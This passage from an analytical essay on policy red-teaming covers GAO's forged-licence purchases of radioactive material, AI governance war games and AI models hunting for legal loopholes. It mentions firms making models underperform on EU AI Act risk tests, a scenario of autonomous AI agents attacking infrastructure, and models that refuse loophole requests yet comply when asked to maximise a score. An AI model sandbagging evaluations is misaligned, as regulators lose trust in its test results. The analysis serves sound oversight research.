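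GAO said the teams had carried enough material for two dirty bombs. NRC officials replied that their threshold for concern was much higher. The NRC also said it knew about the problem of counterfeit documents and was working on it. The border agency, Customs and Border Protection, agreed to develop a way to check for them. It took corrective action, but GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that outside audits in 2008 and 2018 found the agency had not carried this out properly.

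### 2007: a licence by post

In 2003, GAO recommended that the NRC verify how buyers would use radioactive material before they could purchase it. The NRC referred this to a working group and issued guidance in December 2006. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO tested whether the new guidance was enough.

Investigators applied for two licences in the names of companies that existed only on paper. The NRC granted one company a licence in about four weeks without visiting it. An agreement state told the other that an examiner would inspect its premises first, as the state always did, and the investigators withdrew that application. They then altered the genuine NRC licence to raise the amount it appeared to allow. Two suppliers accepted the altered copy and agreed to sell machines that together contained a category 3 quantity.

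The compulsory visit had therefore worked, but the NRC's optional one had given no protection. The sellers' checks had also failed. One supplier told the investigators that it did not ask the NRC to confirm the licences customers sent.

The NRC suspended licensing on 1 June 2007, the day GAO told it the results, and issued interim guidance 11 days later. It publicly played down the danger, comparing radiation from the kind of bomb described by GAO with radiation from a CAT scan (NRC, 2007). But in September 2008 it told its examiners to stop presuming that applicants were honest and to visit every applicant they did not know. Agreement states had to do the same from March 2009.

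According to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008), an independent panel also found that the NRC had published so much about its procedures that the investigators knew how it would process their application. The panel advised the NRC to consider removing information that would help a malicious applicant.

GAO had also asked the NRC to explore ways of preventing counterfeit licences, and GAO later marked this recommendation as implemented. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) explains that site visits had made a licence harder to obtain. That is true, but a visit doesn't stop someone from altering a licence afterwards.

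In its 2016 *Response to Requests for Information*, the NRC explained to Senator Dianne Feinstein that a forged licence would be useless if sellers verified each licence with the regulator and a national system tracked the material. The NRC built both systems, but made them compulsory only for category 1 and 2 material.

### 2016: one visit in three

In 2015 the investigators returned to test the site visits. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), they set up three companies, rented empty premises for each, and applied to an NRC office and two agreement states. They deliberately did nothing to make the premises look like a working business, so that a careful visitor would realize the companies were fake.

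The NRC office and one state refused a licence after their visits. In the other state, the official accepted promises about facilities and staff that did not exist and handed over a licence at the end of the visit. The investigators used the licence to get a commitment for a category 3 quantity from one seller, and used an altered copy to get a similar commitment from a second seller. Together, the two quantities would have reached category 2.

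This is fair evidence that the visits worked when officials carried them out properly, but three attempts are too few to estimate how often officials did so. The NRC pointed out that GAO had seen its non-public guidance, which made the test easier than a real fraud, but the investigators also made it harder by leaving the premises empty.

According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the state revoked the licence and warned the sellers. The NRC reminded all the states of the guidance, ran online training and had them assess their own procedures. In 2019 it revised the guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants and to include questions about security.

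The NRC told Feinstein that the test had revealed "a single, isolated failure on the part of an individual". But in the same letter it reported that the state, in its own analysis, had also found fault with its management. The NRC had reviewed that state in 2010 and 2014 and found no weakness in how it applied the guidance, and the state's latest ratings were satisfactory in every area. By contrast, one of the regulators that refused a licence had recently been under special oversight, partly because of problems with its licensing staff. A review every four years evidently can't show how an examiner will treat an applicant who is lying.

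### 2022: no application at all

The last test skipped the licensing process. The investigators forged licences and ordered category 3 quantities from two American sellers, who accepted the copies, took payment and shipped the goods. In the earlier licensing tests, they had stopped once sellers agreed to supply them. This time they refused the packages on delivery, so the material never left the control of the sellers and shippers.

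The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports five shell companies in four states and three orders. The third order failed because the foreign seller contacted the state regulator, which recognised the licence as a fake and called the FBI. No US rule required the seller to check the licence, and it lost a sale by doing so. GAO had been asking for this control since 2016, and it worked the one time a seller used it.

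The investigators had also hoped to retest the border agency's document checks, but they could not arrange an import that was both safe and a proper test. This round therefore produced no evidence about whether that repair works.

Afterwards the NRC reminded sellers that they could call the regulator to verify a licence, and asked trade associations to encourage their members to do so. It also sped up work on a rule that would make verification compulsory for category 3.

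### From issuing licences to verifying them

Sellers were already failing to verify licences in 2007. Site visits later made a genuine licence harder to get, so the investigators switched to the next-best route, as expected when the best one becomes harder. The visits were still useful, but no improvement to them could stop a buyer who never applied for a licence.

The NRC gives a narrower explanation for the 2022 result. It says that the changes after 2007 were meant to stop illegitimate companies from obtaining category 1 and 2 quantities, and that GAO did not try to buy those. GAO confirms that it avoided these quantities because sellers must verify the licences for them. On this account, the earlier changes worked and the 2022 test did not challenge them.

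But smaller purchases add up. Suppose one unit is the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury. A purchase of six units is in category 3 because it is below ten. Two such purchases from different sellers total 12 units, which is a category 2 quantity, but each seller has handled only a category 3 quantity. Any threshold that applies to each transaction separately has this weakness, whatever its level. The AI developer in an earlier example exploits the same weakness by splitting its product to stay below a testing threshold.

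Compulsory verification would catch a forged licence but would not necessarily show how much a buyer already holds, because the national system doesn't track category 3. GAO therefore wanted tracking as well. NRC staff had recommended it in 2009, partly because of the danger of accumulation, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two. In 2021 the commissioners decided against tracking category 3 and against security requirements aimed at accumulation.

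### Is the risk worth the cost?

The NRC and GAO disagree about which harms to count. According to GAO, the NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with quantities much larger than category 3. GAO also counts the consequences of evacuating and cleaning up a contaminated area, and estimates that a category 3 dirty bomb could cause hundreds of deaths during evacuation and cost billions of dollars. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million.

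Annie Caputo, one of the four commissioners who voted on the verification rule, argued against it in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112* (2024). She wrote that it would affect more than 4,000 licensees and cost $23.1 million without any quantified gain in safety or security. She added that a 2017 staff assessment had found no significant change in the threat since 1975, and that in 2022 a federal task force had found no significant gaps that agencies were not already addressing.

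The cost works out at less than $5,800 per licensee. Suppose an attack would cost *D* dollars and the rule would reduce the chance of one by *p* over the period that the $23.1 million covers. Leaving aside deaths and discounting, the rule pays for itself if

*p* × *D* > $23.1 million

If *D* is $1 billion, *p* has to be at least 2.3 percentage points. If *D* is $10 billion, 0.23 points is enough. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the rule would achieve either, and GAO's tests can't settle it because they show that a determined buyer could succeed, but not how many people will try. On GAO's podcast, Allison Bawden, one of the directors responsible for the 2022 report, said that as far as GAO knew, nobody had yet used these weaknesses to obtain material for harm.

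Caputo's other argument is weaker. She wrote that GAO's audits had found "isolated instances" of poor implementation and no problem with the requirements themselves. This fits the official who handed over a licence in 2015, but not the 2022 purchases. The rules let a seller of category 3 material rely on a copy of the buyer's licence, so sellers could follow them and still supply a forger. Reminding sellers to obey the rules would not have helped.

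### A tie and an open finding

The verification rule took a long time to fail.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 2016 | GAO recommends that sellers verify category 3 licences with the regulator |
| September 2017 | NRC staff send the commissioners their analysis |
| December 2021 | The commissioners tell staff to draft a rule |
| July 2022 | GAO reports its two purchases and asks for verification immediately |
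| December 2022 | Staff deliver the draft |
| March 2024 | The commissioners tie, and the draft fails |
| April 2024 | The NRC ends the rulemaking |

The commissioners took more than four years to ask for the draft, the staff took a year to write it, and the commissioners took another 15 months to vote. Meanwhile, the NRC could have ordered sellers to phone the regulator. Officials told GAO that they had this power but saw no sufficient basis for using it.

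Christopher Hanson and Bradley Crowell voted to approve the draft. Crowell wrote in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* that it dealt appropriately with the weaknesses GAO had found in 2016 and 2022. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024), Caputo and David Wright each approved part of it and disapproved part. The NRC's official notice, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024), states that the Commission was "unable to reach a decision".

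Caputo's vote contains most of what a decision to accept a risk needs, including reasons and a request that staff report any evidence of a greater threat. But the Commission never adopted those reasons. The commissioners tied, which left the old rule in place. A weakness can stay open indefinitely this way without a majority ever choosing to accept it. Waiting for evidence also works poorly for rare attacks, since the first clear evidence may be an attack.

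GAO's public list of recommendations at least keeps the finding visible. As of March 2026, it still showed both of the 2022 recommendations as open. The NRC had taken no further action on verification. It had also postponed adding security features such as QR codes to licences, and expected to finish that work between January and March 2027. Of the three recommendations from 2016, GAO had closed only the one on security reviews for new applicants, based on the 2019 guidance.

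Meanwhile, the NRC has been rewriting its regulations under a May 2025 executive order that set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules. In April 2026, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (NRC, 2026) proposed changes to the security rules for the two highest categories. Another proposal, published in May (NRC, 2026), aims to reduce the burden of licensing, but its list of major changes does not include verification for category 3.

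The May proposal would also let some users, including those with portable gauges, register for a general licence instead of applying for a specific one. The fixes after 2007 and 2016 relied on examiners questioning applicants, so a change in who has to apply is a good reason for another test.

### Red teams that stay

GAO could return to the same controls for 16 years because checking on other agencies is its job. It was independent of the NRC, could investigate undercover and published what it found, though it could not make the NRC act. Most policy red teams disband when the exercise ends, leaving no one to check what happened to their findings.

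The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a more permanent arrangement. Its first report, in July 2024, criticised groupthink in the country's pandemic planning. It called on the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to use red teams regularly to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind their preparations for major emergencies. The members were to come from outside government and the civil service, which should make it easier for them to question assumptions that officials share. Finland's Science Sparring also uses outside critics, but ministries use them on particular drafts.

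The same report also recommends that governments publish the findings of an emergency exercise within three months and, within six, an action plan stating what each body will do. It recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Together these steps would give each finding a responsible body and a date, and the next exercise could serve as a retest if its organisers attacked the old weaknesses again.

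The UK government responded in January 2025 and promised a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, which it held that autumn. Pegasus addressed the call for regular exercises, but a rehearsal does not replace outside red teams. A standing team would need to see plans in draft, and a minister would have to answer its findings by a fixed date. The team would also need the right to retest without an invitation, since the officials who closed a finding have little reason to ask for another test.

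## What exercises on AI policy have tested

GAO's investigators forged licences to attack a control that officials were already enforcing. In three sets of exercises on AI policy, by contrast, players pursued their own goals or reacted to a crisis, and nobody was assigned to defeat a stated policy. Researchers have attacked AI rules more directly in written analyses and in experiments where AI models look for gaps in laws.

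### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its AI researchers and computing power among projects. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep them secret afterwards. The facilitator then decides all the results together, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and soft power. If a team builds AI that would change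 society as much as farming or the steam engine did, another roll helps decide whether the AI is safe.

The facilitators describe 12 groups of recurring events. Teams hacked each other to steal research. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Governments tended to react to problems AI had already caused, and ran short of inventive ideas for regulation. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

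In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team that had built this AI the chance to delay using it for safety reasons. No team accepted, which is surprising because many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. But the game has formal victory conditions, and a player who wants to win may take a gamble that a real leader would refuse.

The game comes closest to testing a policy when the players sign a treaty. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. The facilitator made cheating harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

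These results make cheating look plausible, but they don't show which treaty would withstand it. Players wrote the agreements during the game, sometimes in its last minutes, and the facilitator judged how hard it would be to cheat. Asking about cheating also reminded every team that it was an option. To test a treaty properly, organisers could write it before play, give one team inspectors with specific powers, and tell the other team to hide a project from the inspectors.

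In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects research on how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out the games that used it, so their review contains little about particular policies.

### What the facilitators remember

The three facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also written reports to clients for about a quarter of the games, and otherwise relied on memory. Each listed the patterns separately, and then a colleague who had not run any games led a session to combine the lists. This was sensible, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. They mostly reported frequencies as "often" or "in quite a few games", which nobody can check.

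A bigger problem is that the same three people helped to design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the review. They built some of the patterns they reported into the rules. For example, they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, then observed that governments struggled to keep up. They also found that China could nationalise AI companies more easily than the United States, but when the US team tried it, facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the games can't confirm them.

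The choice of players may explain other patterns. The facilitators report that trust and agreements usually suffered when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, and that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Most groups came through word of mouth, and players tended to be young, educated and affluent. The pattern may therefore reflect how these players imagine a Republican president as much as how one would treat an AI agreement.

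Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and suggest that other teams develop their own games so people can compare results. They also think policymakers may get more from narrower games about specific risks.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND kept better records of a more limited exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a dedicated notetaker recorded the discussion.

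In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

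The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the mix varied considerably between groups. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth consisted of 11 officials. The table shows how widely some of their concerns were shared.

| What participants raised | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| Who was behind the attack | All four |
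| Whether more attacks would follow | All four |
| Whether the government could shut down the machines at risk | All four |
| How to strike back at the AI agents | All four |
| How to cooperate with other countries, including China | All four |
| How the public would react | Two |
| What shutdown switches would mean for security and civil rights | Two |
| Whether the agents had compromised ordinary communications | One |

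Agreement among such different groups is some evidence that the concerns don't depend on who took part. But all four groups faced nearly the same scenario, in which the attacker's identity was hidden and participants had to say how they would respond to that uncertainty. Any group would be expected to discuss it.

Participants said they cared who was behind the attack because the answer would change their response. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had launched it, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI agent had. The United States could hardly do both at once, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response in the second. Participants therefore also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

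The last row of the table shows what the exercise lost by having no red team. After learning about the AI agents, every group recommended a response that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks needed for that coordination. If a red team had played the agents, an obvious first move would have been to cut or fake communications on those networks, and all four groups would have had to deal with it.

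The exercise also had no finished policy to attack. Participants said the government needed playbooks, including one for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, but the exercise did not produce any. Once someone writes the shutdown playbook, a red team could ask what happens if an attacker forges the order. The attacker could then use a power meant to protect hospitals to shut them down, much as the red team used the electoral commission's removal power against genuine advertisements.

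Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly, which would help show how much difference this ability makes. RAND may also give participants ready-made playbooks to criticise. That would bring the exercise closer to a policy test, although participants still wouldn't have to beat someone using the playbook.

### Germany, the Netherlands and France

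RAND Europe used the same two-turn format with serving officials in three countries. It worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, who played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

In the first turn, criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government in the scenario has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Ministers can pressure the company, but only by admitting their own failure and harming a business they had promoted as a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer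 solves the problem.

The second model partly acts as a red team, because it defeats any plan that depends on controlling one company. But the organisers scripted this twist in advance, so it could not exploit a mistake in a particular cabinet's plan, such as forgetting to protect a hospital.

The officials found several gaps in their preparations:

- They had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing.
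- National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to set priorities.
- Governments couldn't evaluate the model themselves and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks.
- They depended on the developer for other information too, and could get only what it chose to share.
- International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

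Senior officials are well placed to know what their own governments lack, so this list of problems is credible. The evidence for the solutions is weaker because no opponent tried to exploit their flaws.

The first gap shows what an opponent might add. Suppose a government will declare a national crisis if criminals use any one AI model in 100 serious attacks within a week. A red team playing the criminals could carry out 60 attacks with each of two models, for a total of 120 without triggering the declaration, just as a buyer could combine two small purchases of radioactive material. A red team playing the developer could count a campaign against 50 hospitals as one incident. A hostile state could cross the threshold with FlowGPT, hoping that the government would shut down its own national champion. The first two moves would make the policy fail, and the third could make it backfire.

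### Lawful ways around the EU's AI Act

Yew and colleagues red-team an actual law, the EU's AI Act. They look for "avoision", their term for when a firm obeys a law's wording but defeats its purpose. The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education, and on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines for breaking the law can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has a reason to look for ways to escape the duties without breaking the law.

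The researchers sort such strategies by how much of the Act the firm is trying to avoid.

A firm can try to stay outside the Act's scope. Suppose a company outside the EU uses AI to rank applicants for jobs in Lyon. The Act applies if people in the EU use the AI's output. The company could have employees abroad read the ranking and send the employer their own recommendation, then argue that only a human judgement had entered the EU. The Act's drafters anticipated some of this, and wrote in its preamble that it should cover output intended for use in the EU. But the company could still argue that the recommendation was its employees' output, not the AI's. Having employees review the ranking may not protect applicants, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI.

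A firm that can't escape the Act's scope can look for an exemption. The Act exempts some open-source AI from some or all of its duties, because sharing technology should help other businesses and researchers. A large company could gain this exemption by publishing a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run, which would do little to help them. The Act also exempts AI for scientific research, and a company might label commercial work as research. This could be risky, since Yew and colleagues note that several defendants in US patent cases have unsuccessfully claimed an exemption for experiments while trying to make money.

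The remaining strategies aim for a category with lighter duties. A company that makes AI for schools could present its product as a general-purpose model that is useful in education, and argue that the high-risk duties don't apply even though schools might use it in exactly the same way. A company could also make a model underperform on the tests that help decide whether it poses systemic risk. Yew and colleagues compare this to the devices Volkswagen installed to reduce emissions during testing. Those devices were illegal, so a court might well treat deliberate underperformance as evasion too.

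The EU amended the Act in July 2026, after Yew and colleagues had published their analysis. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in certain regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the independent information site euaiact.com. It also added two prohibited practices. These prohibitions apply from 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its risk-based approach and that the main changes concern deadlines, supervisors' powers and legal clarity.

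New deadlines don't change what counts as an AI system, as open source or as a high-risk use, so these routes probably remain open. Clearer powers for supervisors could make it riskier for a company to rely on a weak argument. Education is one of the listed high-risk uses, but the delay means a company gains less from relabelling its school product until the duties begin. Regulators could use the extra time to red-team the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act as too demanding, but also calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

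Most of the strategies are still hypotheses, and courts may reject some of the arguments. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act, which was new when they wrote, and relied largely on comparisons with other laws. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover. They also cite the recruitment software company Workday, which has proposed that AI rules apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in a decision. A company could use that wording to argue that its system merely advises.

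Nobody played the regulator, so the suggested fixes have not been tested against a second attack. One fix is to state that the EU's AI Act still covers an AI system when a company puts a person or ordinary software between it and the user. If the wording is too broad, a teacher who asks a chatbot for advice could fall under rules meant for automated grading. Companies could get around wording that is too narrow by adding another person to the chain.

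### Hiding flaws for AI to find

Searching a long statute for such routes is slow, and several researchers have tested whether AI can do it. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) focuses on an especially disruptive kind of gap. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero-day" is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. A legal zero-day is a newly discovered flaw in existing law that causes serious disruption immediately, without a court case first, and takes weeks or months to fix.

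The main example comes from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, people realised that several members held a second citizenship under other countries' laws. The discovery forced out the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and caused about 18 months of disruption. The case doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because the deputy prime minister left only after the High Court ruled.

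Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI models could find flaws that lawyers had planted in existing laws on subjects such as food safety, privacy and citizenship. The lawyers made small changes that looked harmless but stopped the law from working. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions meant that the law no longer covered conduct most people would expect to be illegal. Each puzzle took a lawyer 3 to 10 hours to write. The models received the original and altered versions, and had to find the serious problem as if reviewing legislation before it took effect. Another AI model compared their answers with the lawyer's.

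The best of six models, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time, while the worst, OpenAI's o4-mini, found it 1.85% of the time. But Gemini's margin of error was 13.5 percentage points, and the error ranges for all six models included zero. Sadler and Sherburn say the test distinguishes between models, which seems too strong a claim for results this uncertain.

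The marking adds to the uncertainty. The AI judge agreed with human experts on all 25 answers in the check, but a judge with an 11% error rate would still get all 25 right about one time in 20 (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the check can't rule out an error rate as large as the best model's score. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different, real flaw would have received no credit.

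These models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026. A tax study from the same period, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), was already less reassuring. It tested whether models could understand and invent schemes for reducing tax. None consistently produced workable schemes, but OpenAI's o1-preview produced one that appeared both new and workable. Even one such scheme would give a tax authority reason to worry, because other taxpayers can copy it.

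Expert guidance helped in another tax experiment. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found a known inconsistency in US tax law with only one of three ways of asking. It did better when the researchers directed it towards the problem. They suggest having a language model translate the law into formal rules, then using a logic program to check whether the rules conflict. This could catch contradictions, but a consistent law can still have loopholes, as when landlords used their relatives' names to get around the 90-night limit on short-term lets.

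In the newer study by Liu and colleagues, a model rediscovered 61% of historical loopholes, but this result is hard to compare with a 10% score on the legal puzzles because the tasks were very different. Liu's model could try many plans and learn from their scores, and it may already have read about the loopholes. The puzzles required a model to find one hidden change by reading.

Liu and colleagues also repeated their experiment with four other models, which rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the loopholes. About 13% of the main model's distinct strategies in the historical simulations matched none of the known repairs. Some of these may be new loopholes and others may not work, so a lawyer would have to check them.

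Here too, the wording of the request mattered. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but hardly ever when told to get the highest score under the rules. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. An organiser who wants AI to look for weaknesses in a draft law may therefore do better to give it a goal, such as paying less tax, than to ask it to cheat. Officials have good reason to try this first, because real tax avoiders can do the same.

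The legal puzzles also suggest a way to measure human red teams. A lawyer could hide ten flaws in a draft law before an exercise, without telling the players, and remove them afterwards. Suppose the red team finds four of them, along with six flaws that the drafters hadn't known about. If the team is equally good at finding both kinds, it has found 40% of the unknown flaws, so there are about 15 in total and nine remain. This estimate would be too low if the planted flaws were easier to spot than the real ones, and too high if they were harder.

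## How well the results hold up outside the game

When a red team gets round a rule, people can draw three different conclusions. In the short-term lets example, red registered one flat in the names of several relatives. The council could conclude that the loophole exists, that real landlords would use it, or that the 90-night limit would fail because of it. A game is much better evidence for the first conclusion than for the other two.

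A lawyer can confirm a loophole that a red team finds by reading the rule. For a control already in use, one successful attack is enough to show that the control can be beaten, as when GAO's investigators bought radioactive material with forged licences.

Whether landlords would use the loophole depends on what they would earn and risk, and whether they have an easier option. The council could look at cities with similar limits, or ask landlords. GAO's purchases left this kind of question open.

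Whether the limit would fail depends on how many owners evade it. Suppose that without the limit, 1,000 flats would each be let for 100 nights a year more than it allows, or 100,000 excess nights in total. If one owner in ten uses relatives' names to evade the limit and the rest obey, it prevents 90% of those nights and 10,000 remain. If six in ten do, 60,000 remain. The exercise can't show what share of owners would do this, so the council would need a pilot or data from elsewhere.

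The claim about what landlords would do is the most disputed because it depends on whether players behave like the people they represent. Researchers have tested this directly.

### Acting out a dispute

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, asked whether people who act out a real dispute reach the same decision as the real parties. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green used six disputes, including one about nurses' pay. In the nurses' dispute, groups of five people, usually students, played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each person read a role and a description of the dispute. The group then negotiated, typically for 45 minutes to an hour, and chose the outcome from a list. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the real settlement.

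Two other groups, students and experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), read the same descriptions and predicted the outcomes without role-playing. Averaged over the six disputes, the role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the students 28%, compared with 27% for guessing.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one dispute, in which the opposing party had not taken part, and added three. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

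| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists seek public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms firm tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers consider a costly investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
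| Employee contests a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Single role-plays predicted the wrong outcome 38% of the time. The most common answer across several groups was right in seven of the eight disputes. In the eighth, the most common answer was wrong, and running more groups would only have made it look more certain.

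Green and Armstrong (2009) also tested a simpler method, in which forecasters imagine themselves in each party's position without acting out the dispute. In *Role thinking*, they collected forecasts for nine disputes from 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the same disputes were right 60% of the time.

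An analyst who red-teams on paper, exploring a scenario "from an adversary's perspective", in CSER's phrase, is doing much the same as those postgraduates. The analyst may still find loopholes, since they exist no matter who thinks of them, but would probably be poor at predicting which one an opponent would choose.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In a related study of experts who predicted conflicts unaided, Innovations Report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28% of high-confidence forecasts were accurate, compared with 41% of low-confidence ones. With only 68 and 35 forecasts, the difference could be chance, but the result gives a control team no reason to favour its most confident judge.

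### How far to trust the 62%

Some commentators objected that Green might have picked disputes that don't suit game theory. Green chose the three new disputes to resemble ones that game theorists had tried to predict before. The game theorists did better on these, at 39%, but the role-players scored 63%.

Eight disputes is a small sample, no matter how many people took part. Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times (0.5⁸) if the methods were equally good. That is decent evidence of a difference in disputes like these, but Green couldn't show that these eight were typical.

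The game theorists' forecasts may not have been a fair test of game theory. Green emailed 558 people for the original study, and only 21 returned forecasts. They were unpaid, and there is no sign that any of them built a formal model.

For six of the eight disputes, the list of possible outcomes was drawn up after the real dispute had ended. Everyone chose from the same lists, so this doesn't easily explain why role-players did better. But it probably made the task easier for everyone, because a real forecaster has to think of the options as well as choose between them. The marking was also debatable, because for three disputes most of the five raters Green recruited thought that no listed option fully matched what had happened.

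Role-players also worked in groups, while many of the forecasters worked alone. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no sign that collaboration improved accuracy, so group work is a less likely explanation.

The largest gap is the lack of independent replication. Armstrong had used four of the original six disputes in earlier research, and in 2005 Green could find no comparable studies except his and Armstrong's. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the biases in the original design had favoured the game theorists, but he was not a neutral judge.

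A recent experiment with AI models had a contrary result, though it isn't a replication. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, asked models which groups an AI policy would help or harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single prompt covering all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate agents that each represented one group. Letting the agents talk to each other did not consistently improve their scores. The models were old, another model had extracted the reference answers from expert analyses, and the task was to predict a policy's effects, not a negotiated decision. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI players who talk to each other will be as accurate as Green's students.

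The 62% does not carry over to red-team games either. Green's players represented a few parties close to a decision and chose from a short list, whereas a policy's opponents may number in the thousands, have years to adapt and invent their own moves. A red player whose job is to defeat a rule may also pursue that goal harder than a landlord who has a family and a day job. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that acting out both sides is better than imagining them.

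Even an accurate role-play may not persuade anyone. In 1999 New Zealand's government split up a state-owned electricity generator, and executives at a rival, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the companies in the new market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, and nobody seems to have published the forecast beforehand.

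### Bombing North Vietnam

Judging a game against later events requires knowing whether its prediction was specific, whether someone recorded it beforehand, and whether anyone counted failed predictions as well as successful ones. Sigma II-64, a Pentagon game held in September 1964, does well on the first two criteria.

A US government war game tested whether bombing North Vietnam would reduce its support for the insurgency in the South. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, played on the blue team, and a Defense Department official played Ho Chi Minh. The blue team bombed more and more heavily until the control team credited it with destroying every target on the original list, yet fighters kept moving south. The conclusion was that bombing would stiffen North Vietnam's will to resist. In March 1965 the United States began Operation Rolling Thunder, which increased the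 bombing gradually, and North Vietnam went on fighting.

The organisers recorded the prediction in a 1964 report, so it was not invented afterwards. The part about whether bombing would stop the North's support was also specific enough to test, though a country's "will" is harder to measure. But the organisers gave no probability, and a fair score would include the rest of the game. In the game, Blue mined Haiphong harbour in spring 1965 and was striking targets in China by the end. In reality, the United States did not mine the harbour until 1972 and did not go to war with China.

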